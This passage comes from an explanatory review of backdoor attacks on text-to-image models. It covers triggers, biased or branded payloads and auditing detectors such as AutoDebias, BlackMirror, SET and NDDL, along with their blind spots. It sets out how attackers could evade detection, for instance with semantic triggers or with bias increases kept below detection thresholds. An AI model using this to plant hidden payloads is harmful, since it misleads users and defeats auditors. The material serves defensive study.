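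On sexual prompts, Buster removed 92.1% of the unsafe pictures as counted by NudeNet and 95.4% as counted by Q16, more than any of the barriers in the earlier comparison. It also removed over 90% in each of the other six I2P categories, which include violence, hate and self-harm. Its reported rate on prompts from 4chan is 100%, but this may be based on very few pictures, because nearly all the other methods' rates in that test are multiples of one-seventh.

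The defence slightly degrades the model's output. On ordinary captions, FID rose from 17.0 to 17.9 and the CLIP score fell from 24.7 to 24.1. On harmless rewrites of the 4chan prompts, the CLIP score fell more, from 19.5 to 18.0. The degradation seems to be greatest for prompts close to the forbidden ones, as Chen and Zhu found for backdoors planted by attackers.

Since Buster is part of the encoder, it still works after a user removes an open model's safety filter, but replacing the encoder with a clean copy would remove Buster too. It is better suited to hosted services, where users can't change the model.

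Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, considered users who have their own unrestricted model. (They are not the team behind the hateful memes.) With Textual Inversion, people can teach a model a new word for a particular thing, such as the Eiffel Tower, and share that word as a small file. The publisher may worry that somebody will use the file to make a picture of the tower on fire and spread a false rumour.

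The publisher can train the file so that combining it with a forbidden word produces an unrelated picture, such as a red teapot. The team tested this on four categories: deception, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking content. Human inspectors checked how often the forbidden content failed to appear.

- With ordinary files, it failed to appear in 2% to 23% of pictures.
- With the backdoored files, it failed to appear in 99% to 100%.
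- With three forbidden words in one file, the rate was 99%.

The block was hard to remove without ruining the file. Random changes to the file never lowered the protection rate below about 93%, and larger changes also spoiled the pictures of the tower. But the file can block only a short list of words, so a synonym may get through. The block also affects only pictures made with that file, so it protects the Eiffel Tower from one kind of misuse but leaves the rest of the user's model unrestricted.

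Users are supposed to notice these payloads. Somebody who asks for a nude picture and gets a cat will quickly understand that the model has refused, but a user whose harmless prompt sets off the block will be confused. A service could avoid that confusion by showing a message, which Zhao and colleagues say their method can also do.

### When the user is the victim, and when the user is the attacker

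Copied prompts and tools for improving prompts can carry a look-alike trigger to people who never wanted an unsafe picture, as in the attack by Struppek and colleagues. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes such triggers as difficult to spot from the text alone. One of its examples, the accented "phôto", is easier to see than a Cyrillic letter, but people who paste a long prompt may not notice either.

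The victim sees the payload at once, but the harm may already be done, for instance if a teacher is generating pictures in front of a class. If the victim complains, staff will see a harmless-looking prompt. If they retype it, they remove the trigger and get a normal picture, so they may conclude that the user is mistaken or lying. They can reproduce the problem only if they have kept the exact characters the user submitted.

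A filter on finished pictures could prevent this. It should work fairly well for nudity, because researchers often use a nudity detector to decide which pictures count as successes. Briglia and colleagues used NudeNet for some of their counts, and a service can run NudeNet as a filter. Violence is harder to stop with the usual tools, since none of the 17 concepts in Stable Diffusion's built-in checker covers it. Briglia and colleagues report no test with a filter on, so it is unclear how many of the violent pictures would reach a user.

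In the test by Braun and colleagues, the person typing the trigger wants the unsafe picture, so nobody complains. If the service relies on concept erasure and doesn't check finished pictures, the only evidence may be an odd string of characters in its logs. A filter on finished pictures would work as well against this user as it does to protect a victim.

A secret trigger for unsafe images is less useful to someone who runs a generator at home because, as Wu and colleagues point out, people can still download versions of Stable Diffusion without the restrictions. It is more useful on a hosted service, where users can't choose the model and the owner believes the model can no longer produce unsafe images.

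## 2024 to 2026: how auditors search for hidden payloads

An auditor who knows which prompt to try and what to look for can find most payloads by generating pictures and counting those that contain the payload. The number of pictures needed depends on how often the payload appears.

One of the models with a planted logo drew it in 10.5% of its pictures, whatever the prompt. The chance that n pictures all lack the logo is 0.895ⁿ, so an auditor needs 28 pictures to have about a 95% chance of getting it at least once. A single odd emblem is easy to dismiss, and an auditor who wants the same chance of getting the logo at least twice needs 44 pictures.

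### Telling two models apart

A payload such as a dark-skinned doctor calls for a comparison, because clean models draw dark-skinned doctors too. If the auditor has a clean model, a standard formula gives the number of pictures to generate with each model:

n = (1.96 · √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

Here p is the bias rate of the tampered model, q is the clean model's rate, and m is their average. The constant 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table applies the formula to rates that Naseh and colleagues measured for their word-pair triggers.

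| Prompts | What the auditor counts | Clean → tampered | Pictures from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words: doctor, reading | Dark-skinned people | 18.2% → 80.8% | about 10 |
| Both words: Chinese, eating | Old people | 43.9% → 68.8% | about 60 |
| Only "professor" | Women | 14.7% → 59.7% | about 20 |
| Only "doctor" | Dark-skinned people | 16.6% → 33.9% | about 100 |

All of these are small jobs for a company, but the auditor has to know the prompt and what to count, and needs a clean model.

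### Searching a million pairs

An auditor who knows the payload but not the trigger might suspect that the trigger is one of 1,000 nouns combined with one of 1,000 verbs or adjectives. Testing every pair with ten pictures from each of two models would require 20 million pictures. At four seconds a picture, one machine would take about two and a half years. A hundred machines, which a large company could afford, would take about nine days.

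The larger problem is false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50,000 of the million pairs by chance. Retesting the flagged pairs with fresh pictures would leave about 2,500 after the second round and 125 after the third. However, each round has a one-in-five chance of missing the real trigger, so the trigger would survive all three only about half the time. Generating about 50 pictures per pair from the start would avoid most false alarms, but it would require 100 million pictures.

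Several of Naseh's payloads leaked, meaning they also appeared when a prompt contained only one of the trigger words. Auditors can therefore search with fewer pictures by testing words one at a time. Testing the 2,000 words with 100 pictures per word from each model takes 400,000 pictures, or about 19 days on one machine. This would probably expose the professor and the doctor, but not the yellow wall, which hardly leaked.

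These calculations also assume the auditor knows which attribute to count. An auditor who doesn't would have to check every set of pictures for skin colour, age, hats, ties, wall colours and anything else an attacker might choose.

### Letting a model name the bias

*AutoDebias*, first published in August 2025 and revised in February 2026, describes a way to find the attribute automatically. The program generates a few pictures from a prompt and gives both to a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model lists details that recur in the pictures but weren't in the prompt, and suggests alternatives for each. If doctors keep appearing in bandanas, for example, it might suggest a surgical cap.

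With so few pictures, some details recur by chance. The program therefore keeps a detail only if it appears in at least three pictures and if

(share of pictures with the detail) − (share expected without tampering) > 0.6

An older tool, OpenBias, gets its list of suspected biases differently. It has a language model read captions and propose possible biases, then checks the pictures for them. A language model that reads "a doctor reading a book" will probably suggest gender, age and race, but is unlikely to suggest bandanas.

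AutoDebias describes 17 backdoors planted in Stable Diffusion 2 with Naseh's method. Their payloads included a dark-skinned doctor, a bald president, a surgeon in a cowboy hat, a barista with a tattooed arm and a runner in a Nike T-shirt. The detection test used five of the backdoors.

| Payload type | OpenBias | AutoDebias, 3 pictures | AutoDebias, 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (skin colour) | 46.6% | 82.4% | 98.7% |
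| Hairstyle | – | 58.8% | 93.3% |
| Headwear | 15.6% | 80.0% | 96.2% |
| Facial feature | – | 58.9% | 73.0% |
| Accessory | – | 60.4% | 97.1% |
| Average | 31.1% | 68.1% | 91.6% |

The team gives no figures for OpenBias on three of the five types, because it was not designed for details such as spiky hair. Its average of 31.1% therefore covers only two types, while AutoDebias's 91.6% covers all five. AutoDebias still did much better on the two types with figures for both.

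### What the 91.6% measures

The team supplied the triggers by generating the pictures from prompts that set off the payload, such as "a doctor reading a book", so the program did not have to find the right trigger pair among a million. Human annotators also removed ambiguous pictures beforehand. The instructions to the vision-language model included the sentence "The given images must contain biases", which discouraged it from answering that nothing was wrong. The program also tried several sets of pictures and kept the strongest result.

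The 91.6% is therefore the rate at which the program named the right attribute in pictures already chosen to show it. Clean models have many biases of their own, but the team describes no test on one to measure how often the program reports a bias that nobody planted.

The 0.6 threshold should reduce such false alarms, but it also misses moderate biases. If the expected share is the clean model's rate, the dark-skinned doctor is the only one of Naseh's six payloads that would exceed the threshold on varied prompts, with a rise of 62.6 percentage points. The next largest rise was 59.9 points, for the female professor. An attacker who kept the increase to 40 or 50 points would usually escape detection.

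With only ten pictures, chance also affects the result. If the true rate is 68.5% and the expected rate is 8.6%, the professor must be a woman in at least seven of the ten pictures for the audit to detect the bias, which happens about 61% of the time. An auditor can improve the odds by using short, plain prompts, for which Naseh's payloads appeared about 94% of the time on average.

One of the team's own backdoors would fall below the threshold even if the expected rate were zero, because the tampered model drew librarians in red glasses in only 42% to 47% of pictures, depending on the judge. The team did not include this backdoor among the five in its detection test.

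### Training the bias away

After finding a bias, AutoDebias retrains the model. In every third training step, a version of CLIP scores new pictures for the unwanted detail and for the alternatives, and the training rewards the alternatives. The other steps are ordinary training on captioned pictures, which protects the model's general quality. After the repair, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only slightly, from 0.3228 to 0.3220.

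The repair left more bias than the abstract's word "negligible" suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the planted attributes in 90.1% of pictures before the repair and 20.4% after it. Two other judges put the rate after the repair at 11.8% and 15.7%. Fedoras still appeared in 40% to 60% of the pictures meant to trigger them.

To remove a demographic bias and restore the original behaviour, an auditor would need to aim for the clean model's rate, not zero. One judge found dark-skinned doctors in 6.7% of the repaired model's pictures, well below the 18.2% that Naseh and colleagues measured on a clean model. The other two judges gave 20.0% and 43.3%, so it is hard to tell whether the repair went too far or not far enough.

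### Comparing the request with the picture

AutoDebias needs someone to supply a triggered prompt. Other detectors check whether each incoming prompt contains a trigger. A service could run such a detector on every request and discover triggers when users type them.

*BlackMirror*, from March 2026, needs only the prompt and the finished picture. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the objects that the prompt mentions.
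2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture five times over, and the program keeps those that appear in at least three of the lists.
3. The program compares the two lists. Objects that appear in only one of them are suspicious.
4. The program removes some correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five new pictures and checks whether the suspicious difference remains.

If a prompt asks for a dog beside an umbrella and the generator produces a cat beside an umbrella, the cat and the missing dog are suspicious. The auditing program removes the umbrella from the prompt and generates new pictures. If every new picture still has a cat, the program reports a backdoor. Parallel checks look for pasted patches and styles the prompt didn't request.

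The last step prevents the most false alarms, because ordinary generators constantly add things that nobody asked for, such as a tree when the prompt mentions only a dog. BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93% of harmless prompts without this step and 15.1% with it.

The team tested the program on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight combinations of attack and payload. On average it detected 95.4% of the triggered prompts. Its F1 score was 89.5 out of 100, compared with 72.3 for UFID, the older similarity check.

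Half of the prompts in the test contained a trigger, but triggers are rare in real use. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, BlackMirror would raise about 158 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught. It would flag about one harmless request in seven, so a service could not refuse every flagged request. It would have to use the alarms as leads, for instance by looking for the same unexpected object across many of them.

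### When the payload fits the prompt

BlackMirror was tested on swapped objects, a fixed picture, pasted patches and changes of style. None of these payloads involved demographic bias or a brand, so BlackMirror's performance on those is unknown. Its design suggests it would miss many of them.

A red tie might get onto the list of suspicious objects, since the prompt never mentioned a tie. It would then have to appear in all five new pictures, because the program requires an average confidence above 99.9%. A payload that appears in 64.6% of pictures, as the bald president in a red tie did on varied prompts, would appear in all five about 11% of the time. At the 45% rate of the most heavily poisoned logo model, it would do so about 2% of the time.

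The new prompts may also lack the trigger. BlackMirror removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt on the assumption that they are unrelated to the trigger. That assumption holds when an invisible character turns a dog into a cat, but it fails when the trigger is the word "coffee" and the picture shows coffee in a Starbucks cup. Removing the coffee from the prompt also removes the trigger, so the logo disappears and the program wrongly classifies it as a harmless accident.

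Brands can also go undetected because the program, when comparing its two lists, treats two objects as the same if one is a typical example of the other. A Tesla is a typical electric car, so it would probably not count as a difference. The check for patches looks for regions that seem "visually inconsistent, pasted, or artificially inserted", but Jang and colleagues designed their logos to blend in. The lists cover objects, so they would not include skin colour or age.

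One result from a second round of tests supports this reasoning. When the team replaced motorbikes with bicycles, a smaller change than turning a dog into a cat, BlackMirror caught only 52% of the triggered prompts, compared with 90% for the dog-to-cat change.

### Watching the model's attention

Detectors with access to the model can use signals that the finished picture doesn't show. Several of them examine cross-attention, the part of the denoising network that connects the prompt to the picture. At each step, the network gives every word in the prompt a score for each region of the picture. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then mixes the words' content in those proportions. In symbols, the result is

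R = softmax(S) · V

where S holds the scores, V holds the content that each word contributes, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.

An older detector, T2IShield, looks for prompts in which one word dominates these weights. It worked well on early attacks but poorly on subtler ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, published in April, disturb the attention instead and observe how the model reacts. Their detector, called SET, multiplies all the scores by a factor λ before computing the weights:

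R_λ = softmax(λ · S) · V

A factor below 1 evens out the weights, and a large factor gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring word. SET measures how far R_λ moves from R, which could reveal a trigger. For example, the words in an ordinary two-word prompt might score 1 and 0, while in a triggered prompt the trigger might dominate with a score of 4.

| Factor λ | Ordinary prompt: weight of the stronger word | Triggered prompt: weight of the trigger |
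|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 69% |
| 1 (normal) | 73% | 98% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 100% |

Evening out the weights moves the triggered prompt by 29 points and the ordinary prompt by 18. Sharpening them moves the ordinary prompt by 27 points but the triggered prompt by only 2, because the trigger already has almost all the weight. The team found that in real attacks, which prompt moves more varies from one attack to another.

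SET therefore learns only from harmless prompts. For each of 1,000 such prompts, it applies several factors between 0.2 and 20 during the first five denoising steps and records the size of each change. A small network condenses each prompt's measurements into a point. SET then finds the centre of these points and draws a boundary that contains most of them. It classifies a new prompt as triggered if its point falls outside the boundary.

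The team also argues mathematically that, for factors λ close to 1, the average change is about Γ · (λ − 1)², where the constant Γ depends on the kind of prompt. If Γ differs between ordinary and triggered prompts, the two can be told apart. But the argument assumes this difference and does not cover factors as extreme as 0.2 or 20, so the case for SET rests on the experiments.

Those experiments covered five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SET classified 97% to 99% of prompts correctly for three of them. It got only about 65% right, where guessing would get 50%, for EvilEdit, which rewrites the attention weights directly, and for an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure. In the sentence-structure attack, SET gave a triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a harmless one 92.9% of the time. The scores mostly separated the two kinds of prompt, but the decision boundary was in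 the wrong place, and a defender with no triggered prompts has no easy way to correct it.

### Watching the noise

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NDDL, a detector that tracks how an image generator turns noise into a picture. At each step, NDDL summarises the attention, the half-finished picture and the noise that the network predicts. A small model learns from harmless prompts how this summary normally changes from one step to the next. NDDL flags a prompt if the small model's average forecast error over any short run of steps is too high.

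Against Zhai's attack, accuracy was 63.5% with attention alone and 58.7% with the predicted noise alone, but 99% with all three signals combined. Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99.0%. It was 91.2% in a test on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

NDDL can also identify the trigger by replacing each word of a flagged prompt with words that carry little meaning and checking whether the suspicion score falls. It recovered the exact trigger in 98.8% of cases when the trigger was a single unit of text and in 89.2% when it was a sentence. An auditor could therefore use a single flagged prompt instead of searching through a million pairs.

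Both detectors need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, propose a compromise in which the company keeps the model but gives the auditor a log of the predicted noise at every step. Their detector, TNC-Detect, measures how much the prediction changes between neighbouring steps:

change at step t = average of (ε_t − ε_{t−1})²

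where ε_t is the noise predicted at step t. The auditor works out the normal range for each step from 500 harmless prompts and flags any prompt that goes outside it. The average accuracy over five attacks was 86.1%, with 74.4% for EvilEdit.

The same team also designed a repair that works without identifying the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions of one flagged prompt, keeping its original wording so that the trigger stays in. A second, unaffected generator draws a picture for each version, and the company retrains the tampered model on those pictures, but only for the steps where the noise was abnormal. The repair cut the average success rate of four attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%. Somebody has to check that the second generator draws the prompt normally. This is easy when the attack turns a dog into a zebra, but harder with a subtle bias, because the person checking has to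 know what normal looks like.

The arrangement works if the company doesn't know its model has been tampered with. But a company that planted the payload itself, like the imaginary Y-Tech with its branded burgers, would also supply the logs and the harmless prompts.

### What the detectors have faced

The table lists the payloads behind these results. BlackMirror names its payloads, but SET, NDDL and TNC-Detect describe their tests mainly by attack, so for those three the table gives the payloads that the attacks usually plant.

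| Detector | What it examines | Access it needs | Payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | Whether pictures stay too similar when the prompt changes | Finished pictures | Same as BlackMirror, in BlackMirror's tests |
| BlackMirror | Differences between prompt and picture | Finished pictures | Swapped objects, a fixed picture, patches, styles |
| T2IShield | Whether one word dominates the attention | Model internals | Same as BlackMirror, in BlackMirror's tests |
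| NaviT2I | Unusual neuron activity early in the process | Model internals | Same as BlackMirror, in BlackMirror's tests |
| SET | Attention when scaled up and down | Model internals | Swapped objects, replaced pictures, patches, styles |
| NDDL | Attention, half-finished picture and noise over time | Model internals | Swapped objects, replaced pictures, patches, styles |
| TNC-Detect | Changes in the predicted noise | Noise logs | Swapped objects, fixed pictures, patches |

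The list contains no brand placement that fits the prompt, no demographic slant and no explicit or violent content. AutoDebias has been tested on such biases, but only with the triggers supplied. No tool has yet been shown to find both an unknown trigger and a payload that fits the prompt.

A detector that looks in the right place can find a small payload. In BlackMirror's tests, NaviT2I scored 92.9 out of 100 for patches, which leave most of the picture unchanged, and 88.4 for one of the style changes, which keeps the subject the same. T2IShield scored only 22.2 and 5.9 on the same payloads. The payload's size therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a detector will find it.

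SET, NDDL and TNC-Detect are poorly suited to finding payloads that have no trigger, because they learn what is normal by running harmless prompts through the suspect model. If the model makes every picture gloomier, or adds a logo whatever the prompt, that change becomes part of the normal pattern and no prompt stands out. Comparing the model with a clean one, or looking at a few dozen of its pictures together, would work better.

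### The same detector, 50% or 85%

The accuracy figures vary widely between papers. Three of the papers tested the same older detectors on the EvilEdit attack. The first two used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with everyday captions from COCO. The third used version 1.5 with prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people typed into an image generator.

| Detector | SET paper | TNC-Detect paper | NDDL paper |
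|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 51.8% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| T2IShield (better variant where there are two) | 49.7% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| NaviT2I | 61.2% | 63.4% | 94.8% |
| The paper's own detector | 65.1% | 74.4% | 98.5% |

The first two papers report very similar results for the older detectors. T2IShield does no better than guessing in those papers but reaches 85% in the third, so the third paper's test was probably easier, perhaps because of the prompts. NDDL's 98.5% may be due as much to the test as to the method, and its lead over SET could shrink in a direct comparison.

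The design of the EvilEdit test for SET suggests one cause. The test turned captions that mention a cat into triggered prompts by adding one adjective, then compared them with ordinary captions. The two groups differ little in wording, so a detector that partly relied on unusual wording would lose that advantage. It would also lose it against attackers who use ordinary words as triggers.

### Triggers made of meaning

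Searching word by word relies on the trigger being made of particular words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack whose trigger is instead a scene, defined by who does what to what and where. Any sentence that describes the scene activates the backdoor, whether it is active or passive and even if synonyms replace some of its words.

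This is possible because the text encoder gives sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings. The attacker edits the two matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn an embedding into scores and content. Writing W for a clean matrix and W′ for its edited copy, the attack minimises, for both matrices,

Σ ‖W′cᵢ − Wc*‖² + λ · Σ ‖W′fⱼ − Wfⱼ‖²

where the cᵢ are embeddings of several paraphrases of the scene, c* is the embedding of the prompt for the attacker's picture, and the fⱼ are embeddings of fragments of the scene's description. The first sum makes every paraphrase produce the attacker's picture. The second keeps the model normal when a prompt contains only part of the scene.

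If two embeddings differ by a small amount ε, their products with W′ differ by at most ε times the size of W′. Paraphrases the attacker never used will therefore also work if their embeddings are close enough. The effect weakens as a prompt's meaning moves away from the scene.

The attacker's picture contains several related things instead of one, so no single word attracts all the attention, which defeats T2IShield's test. The team reports that the attack succeeded every time, while the detection rates of T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I fell to between 2% and 25.8%. SET and NDDL appeared later, and their main comparisons do not include this attack. NDDL would have difficulty identifying the trigger, because replacing one word may leave the prompt's meaning close enough to set off the payload.

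The second sum is the biggest obstacle for an auditor who searches by prompt. Naseh's backdoors partly reacted to single words from the trigger pair, so an auditor could search one word at a time. Here the training suppresses reactions to fragments, so the auditor would need nearly the whole scene. Even 100 choices each for the subject, action, object and place give 100 million scenes. One sentence per scene would be enough, but that is still a hundred times as many prompts as there are word pairs.

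The drawback for the attacker is that a trigger based on one particular scene reaches fewer people, since few will ask for that scene by chance. This makes the method poorly suited to advertising a common product such as coffee. It better suits an attacker who wants to target the few people likely to describe the scene, or who plans to type the trigger personally.

Comparing a model's files with an official release would reveal edited weights without a search for triggers. The comparison is much less informative for a model that somebody has openly fine-tuned, because legitimate training also changes the weights.

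### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In these studies, the researchers tampered with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues write that backdoored models are "often distributed" as ready-trained weights or community versions, but they do not name one. The other teams cite earlier laboratory attacks as evidence of the threat. None identifies a publicly distributed image model found to contain a hidden hateful, biased or commercial payload. Wu and colleagues cite the closest precedent in this literature, a language model on Hugging Face that stated one false fact.

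The lack of reports is better evidence against some payloads than others. Users of a popular model would probably have reported an unknown logo in every tenth picture, or hateful cartoons when they had asked for cats. But a bias triggered by a word pair that few people type could go unreported for years.

An auditor who suspected a backdoor in a real model would also have to show that somebody had planted it. A community model that puts runners in Nike T-shirts may have learned to do so from sports advertisements. It would be more suspicious if a feature became much more common when two particular words appeared together. In Naseh's tampered model, dark-skinned people were more than twice as common with "doctor" and "reading" together as with either word alone, whereas the clean model's rate for both words was close to its rate for "doctor" alone. Even that pattern could come from an odd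 batch of training pictures. Poisoned training samples or lines added to the model's code would be stronger evidence.
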